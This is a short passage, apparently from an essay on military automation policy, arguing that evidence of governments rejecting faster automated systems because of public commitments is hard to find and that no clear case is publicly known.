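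This argument is also convenient for campaigners, because nobody can see the proposals that were rejected. Evidence would have to come from declassified papers, memoirs or testimony. The most convincing case would be one in which a government turned down a faster automated system because of its promise, even though a commander wanted the system and believed a rival already had one, but no such case is publicly known.
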